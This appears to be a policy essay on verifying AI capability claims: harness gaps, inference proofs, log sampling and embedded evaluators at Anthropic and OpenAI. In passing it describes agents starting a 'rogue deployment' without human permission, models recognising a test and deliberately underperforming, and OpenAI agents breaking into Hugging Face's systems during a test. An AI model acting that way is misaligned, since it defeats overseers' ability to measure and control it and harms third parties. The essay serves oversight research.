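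An evaluator might be able to afford that. In the fictional disclosure record, one attempt in the test harness costs $6. If the price rose in proportion to GPU time, proving every call in 100 such attempts would cost roughly $43,000 to $56,000, about two days of AI use by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile in October 2026. The evaluator could reduce this cost by checking only some of the calls. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) notes that the system proves requests after the model has answered them, so a developer could commit to a full transcript and then prove 150 calls that the evaluator picks at random. If each call were 1,024 tokens, checking them would take about 43 minutes.

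FlashProve can't yet do this for a serious agent because it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context per request. A coding agent can easily exceed that by reading one file.

The proof also covers only what the model did, not what the harness did between calls. An evaluator with access to the harness could check that part by feeding it the replies and tool results recorded in the transcript and confirming that it produced the same prompts. If the harness had to stay secret, the developer would need protected hardware or a separate proof for it. FlashProve itself has a smaller gap. Its developers verified the protocol in the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

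*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that requires less computation. The method records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it answers, which can expose an unauthorized change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker also has to run the model, so the method is better suited to an evaluator who has the weights than to one who sends requests over the internet.

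### Proof that nothing stronger exists

None of these methods can show that a developer has no stronger harness. Suppose again that a company's model scores 31% in the published test but would score 67% in the internal agent. The company could run the published test in protected hardware, with every fingerprint correct, and get a valid signed record of 31%. The stronger harness has its own fingerprint, but the company never has to submit it.

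If the company submitted its internal agent, the same machine could measure both scores and prove the gap between them. A technical proof could therefore confirm almost every number in a disclosure record, including the scores, budgets and dates, but not the label "strongest in-house agent", which is a claim about every other agent the company has.

A developer could make the claim easier to check by blocking requests to its internal models from any harness without a registered fingerprint. An evaluator could then test every registered harness and identify the strongest. noze describes a related scheme that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025 and called an early sketch. In that scheme, a security chip measures each stage of a computer's startup, and a server releases the encryption keys only if the measurements are as expected.

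This would be a nuisance for researchers, who change their tools constantly and would have to register each new version. It would also leave a loophole, because an engineer could write a short script that runs a registered harness many times on the same problem and keeps the best answer. Every request would still come from a registered harness, but the script and the harness together would form a stronger one.

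### Sampling in-house logs

A developer could instead sign a list of the harnesses its staff use, and an inspector could check the list against a random sample of logs from in-house runs. Evaluators working inside the company would be well placed to make this check. If a fraction q of all runs use an undeclared harness, the chance that n random logs include at least one of those runs is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 2% and n = 150, the chance is about 95%.

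| Share of runs with an undeclared harness | Chance that 150 logs include one | Logs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 95.2% | 149 |
| 1% | 77.9% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 52.9% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 13.9% | 2,995 |

The number of logs needed does not depend much on the size of the company, so 150 logs are nearly as informative about a million runs as about ten thousand. But a clean sample doesn't rule out undeclared harnesses. If a company has 10,000 runs a day and 1% of them use an undeclared harness, that is 100 runs, and an inspector who samples 150 logs would miss all of them more than a fifth of the time.

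The calculation assumes that the logs are complete. If staff run the undeclared harness on a system that keeps no logs, a sample of any size will miss it. Staff could do this without intending to deceive anyone. noze notes that Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, does not log requests unless the customer turns logging on. An inspector could look for missing logs by comparing the computing time recorded in the existing logs with the total the company's machines used. A large unexplained difference would undermine the result.

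The developer also must not control which logs are inspected. If it picks the 150 logs, or knows in advance which ones the inspector will ask for, it can leave out or edit unfavorable ones. The developer could first publish a fingerprint of the full set of logs, which would be different if any log were later changed. The inspector could then choose logs using random numbers that neither side could have predicted.

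The inspector must also be able to recognize an undeclared harness. Each log should include the harness's fingerprint as well as the model's name and the number of tokens. Preferably, protected hardware would add the fingerprint so that staff can't mislabel a run. Scripts that start a declared harness many times would be hard to spot from individual logs, so the inspector would also need to see which runs belonged to the same job.

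An inspector who samples runs with equal probability can miss a harness that staff use rarely but for very large jobs. Suppose an undeclared research agent accounts for 0.2% of runs but 5% of all tokens. A sample of 150 runs would have a 26% chance of including it. If the inspector instead weighted each run's chance of selection by its tokens, the probability would be over 99.9%. Finding the agent would show that the signed list was incomplete, but the inspector would still have to run it on the published test to learn whether it was stronger.

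## Inspection by evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but sits in the developer's offices and uses some of its internal systems. They could run a published test on the agent that the developer's staff use and obtain s(m, H, B), the missing score in the harness gap. METR's staff worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI during 2026, and OpenAI has signed up three more organisations. None of these organisations seems to have published such a comparison. They have mostly investigated other questions, such as whether developers could lose control of in-house agents and how much AI is speeding up research. The terms of their access suggest what a comparison would involve and how much of it the public would see.

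### A pilot at four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of in-house AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in May as the Frontier Risk Report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and to non-public information such as the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR could repeat the assessment on a schedule instead of waiting for new releases, because it assessed companies rather than particular models.

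METR investigated whether in-house agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the company's countermeasures.

A better harness could overturn only the second half of that conclusion, which is about what agents are unable to do, and those agents might well run in the company's own harness. Besides running its own tests, METR used what the companies told it about in-house use, which reflects the tools that staff have. Still, METR describes its hands-on access as access to models, and its summary includes no score for any company's own agent. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the finding was already becoming outdated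 when it was published.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a month later, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol still needed OpenAI's approval.

The pilot's other terms were weaker. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Participants could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a flag. A company could easily have removed a harness comparison without a flag too. If its own agent had beaten METR's by 10 points on some software tasks, METR might reasonably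 have decided that this didn't affect its conclusion about rogue deployments.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. This probably made companies easier to recruit, but it would hinder a report on harness gaps, because readers would want to know which company had a gap of 2 points and which had a gap of 36.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a METR team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic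 says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

METR's first large study under deep access ran from August 12 to October 29 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. That suggests METR was not running large batches of its own test tasks through Anthropic's agents.

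For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared growth on that scale since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Current rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
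| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models improved in the past year about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, perhaps because of a weak harness, some of the apparent acceleration would come from better testing. METR's estimate of the acceleration would then be too high, whereas the usual worry is that under-elicitation makes estimates of capability too low.

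METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall multiple is 2, AI contributed a gain of 0.8 and everything else contributed 0.2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But he notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

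The estimate is relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. According to the policy summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She reads its findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

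Cotra's reading is plausible, but the estimate doesn't establish whether it is correct. AI may already have been helping before METR's baseline ends in October 2025, so the multiple over a period without AI help could be higher than 1.9. But the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than the average over METR's baseline. In that case, the multiple would be lower.

For this threshold, METR's approach is better than a harness comparison, because the rate of progress already reflects the agents that staff use. It would not work for hacking or biology, because an in-house agent might be strong at either without affecting the company's rate of progress.

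The public saw little of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

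Anthropic's reason is fair for details of training methods. It would also apply to the design of a very good research harness and perhaps to its score, since a rival who learned that a better harness added 36 points would have a strong reason to build one. A harness comparison done inside Anthropic could therefore be redacted unless the company and the evaluators agree in advance that scores can be published.

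### The two versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) had complained that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and had asked for more evidence that could give early warning. The August report addressed acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, and that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

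The private report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

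Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate but left out the uncertainty. This mattered because the number in the company's threshold is two, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any of METR's estimates. Someone with only the public version would have thought that Anthropic was below the threshold, and would have needed the private version to learn that the company wasn't sure.

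In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The November estimate of 1.9 doesn't prove that they had, because it uses data from after July.

A published inability claim could hide uncertainty in the same way. Suppose a company's in-house agent scores 48% on a test with a threshold of 50%. The company could truthfully report that its model is below the threshold, while noting in a private file that the score might easily have been 53%. An outside reader would need either these figures or an evaluator who had seen them and was free to object. METR was free to object here, and Anthropic let it publish the disagreement, which is good evidence that Anthropic was not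 using its redaction rights simply to remove criticism.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Later that month, OpenAI published its priorities for them, which include giving the company time to fix the problems they find before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI began embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

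The four have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the terms for the others.

| Assessor | Team and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, tests or in-house use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation |
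| Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Some findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Public findings, subject to OpenAI's general rules |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Results on released models only |

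None of these assignments covers whether OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests used a harness as strong as the one its researchers have. OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards as the focus of the first phase, a reasonable choice after the Hugging Face incident. But some of the access it gives assessors could also help them check the harness. OpenAI says assessors get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code where an evaluation needs it. METR can run elicitation experiments on the training run it is studying, and Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the models it receives. However, a test run with an assessor's own tools shows what the model can do in the assessor's harness, not in OpenAI's.

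Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing results about internal-only models. In a harness comparison, Transluce could not publish an unreleased model's score, even in the public version of Codex. The rule would not cover a released model in a private harness, but OpenAI could ask for redactions to protect its intellectual property. If a released model ran in public Codex with an unusually large budget, the budget would be almost the only thing to redact. In every case, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the complete findings.

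Apollo Research, by contrast, cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is awkward, but it could lead Apollo to seek formal confirmation of casual remarks. For example, if an engineer mentioned that her team's agent is much better at hacking tasks than the one in the system card, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

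Many safety researchers were disappointed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

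Von Arx's objection is especially serious for anyone looking for the strongest in-house agent. The only people who know about that agent may be three engineers on a team that assessors have never heard of and so can't ask to interview. Assessors might find the agent in an afternoon by searching internal messages for people recommending tools to one another. A list of staff does less harm in a study of one large training run, because OpenAI can identify most of the relevant people in advance.

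Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees on the facts and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, so readers of its final report should be able to judge how much the limits mattered.

### Running secret tasks through the in-house agent

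The most direct way to measure a harness gap from inside is to give the in-house agent tasks that the evaluator has kept secret. The check could work as follows:

1. The evaluator identifies the agent that staff consider best for the kind of work in question, using the developer's signed list of harnesses and a sample of logs.
2. The evaluator chooses tasks that resemble the threat and that nobody at the company has seen.
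3. Experienced staff set up the agent as they would for their own work, without seeing the tasks.
4. The evaluator runs every task three times: in the published test's harness with its original budget, in the same harness with the in-house budget, and in the in-house agent.
5. The evaluator grades all the runs by the same rules and reads the transcripts for refusals and cheating.
6. The evaluator repeats the comparison on the published test, because the developer's threshold applies to that test.

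Secret tasks prevent the developer from preparing for the check and show whether the in-house agent is better in general or merely tuned to familiar benchmarks. The evaluator also has to determine the gap on the published tasks, because a gap of 13 points on the evaluator's tasks might be 5 or 25 points on the published ones.

Giving both agents the same tasks also makes the result more precise. Let a be the number of tasks that only the in-house agent solves, c the number that only the published test's agent solves, and n the total. The gap is (a − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately:

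√(a + c − (a − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the published test's agent solves 31 of 100 tasks and the in-house agent solves 44, including 28 that both solve. The in-house agent then solves 16 tasks that the published test's agent doesn't (a = 16), and the published test's agent solves 3 that the in-house agent doesn't (c = 3). The gap is 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 21. If each agent had attempted a different set of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been about 6.8 points and the interval would have been roughly zero to 26.

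Secret tasks take a lot of work to write, so an evaluator may have far fewer than 100. With 30 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −2 to 28 points. The evaluator could not rule out that the agents were equally good, or that the in-house agent was good enough to overturn the safety claim. A check this small can reveal a very large gap, but it can't show that a gap is small.

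The check would also make the tasks unreliable for later tests, because they may remain in the developer's logs and the developer could train on them, even by accident. The evaluator could require the developer to delete the logs and could hold back half of the tasks for the next visit. Running the tasks on protected hardware would be safer but much slower.

A more serious danger is that the agent might do real damage. In-house agents can have access to private code and be able to launch jobs, and a hacking test encourages them to break into systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during such a test. The evaluator should therefore run the agent in a copy of its usual environment with fake credentials and no connection to outside systems. This isolation removes some tools that may make the agent more capable, so the evaluator should list what was missing and treat the score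 as a lower bound on the agent's capability.

The agent might also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research reports that in its earlier work with OpenAI, models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behavior. If a model recognized only the published harness as a test and deliberately did worse there, the resulting gap would not be due to tools. To make this less likely, the evaluator could use tasks that look like ordinary staff requests and run them from an ordinary staff account. Using such an account would also make it harder for the developer to supply a weaker agent for the inspection.

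METR's team at Anthropic appears to have most of what it needs for this check, including access to internal tools and experience writing private tasks. It would still need Anthropic's agreement to run dangerous tasks in an in-house agent, and both sides would have to decide beforehand what METR could publish. SecureBio, which works with Anthropic on biological risks, already discloses the scaffolds, tools and settings used in its assessments, but developers can mark confidential business information for redaction. Under such rules, SecureBio could describe its own harness in full without revealing anything about the developer's.

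### From access to evidence

Access alone doesn't provide evidence about a test. An evaluator could work inside Anthropic for a year and learn nothing about the harness gap if nobody ran the two agents on the same tasks. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. In METR's acceleration study, for example, a capable team had excellent access, but different reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A harness comparison is easier to repeat, since a second evaluator could run the same tasks with the same versions of the agents.

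Evaluators still need inside access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. An evaluator with only the finished model also cannot see an in-house harness.

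Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators use their access to try to verify or falsify them. Apollo designed this method for the risk that AI systems covertly work against their developers, but it also suits capability tests well. A developer could claim that no agent in regular use by its staff would score above 50% on its published hacking test. An evaluator could falsify this by finding one such agent that scored 60%. Verifying it would take much longer, because the evaluator would have to search for agents in regular use and test those likely to score above 50%.

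Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. If an evaluator finds a gap large enough to overturn an inability claim, the developer should have to withdraw the claim and either retest the model or rely on safeguards. OpenAI's assessors can take disputes about access and redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which gives them a route to people with authority over the company. However, the terms that Transluce describes don't oblige OpenAI to change a published claim.

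### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

METR has been unusually open about its dependence on strong relationships with companies. It writes that this dependence affected the design of the 2026 pilot and smaller decisions during it. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it was slow to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

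Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot check Anthropic at all. He believes METR has too few staff and no meaningful independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standard for auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors don't need the bank's permission to be there.

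METR can answer some of these concerns. It is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Its staff shortage may ease, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its published conclusions also suggest that it isn't merely protecting a good relationship with Anthropic. It found the evidence in the company's February risk report inadequate, and in November it disagreed with the company about a threshold while METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

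Even with these answers, METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than a paid contractor would, but it can't study an in-house agent without Anthropic's cooperation. If Anthropic withdrew that cooperation, METR would lose the work and Anthropic would lose some credibility. Readers can't tell how often this dependence affects what METR decides to investigate, because reported redactions wouldn't reveal studies that METR never proposed.

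For this reason, evaluators' choice of questions may be more vulnerable to company influence than their conclusions. A harness comparison could embarrass a developer by showing that a safety claim it had published was wrong. An evaluator worried about losing access could leave the comparison out and still write an honest report on something else. The independent auditors required by the September 2026 accord could in principle insist on the comparison, but they too will work by arrangement with the companies.

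METR wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to evaluators and the public. For a harness comparison, the company and the evaluator could agree before testing that the company may redact how its agent works but not the agent's score. If publishing the score would help attackers, the evaluator could instead publish whether the inability claim still holds. The agreement should also let the evaluator announce that a company has refused the comparison or withdrawn from it.
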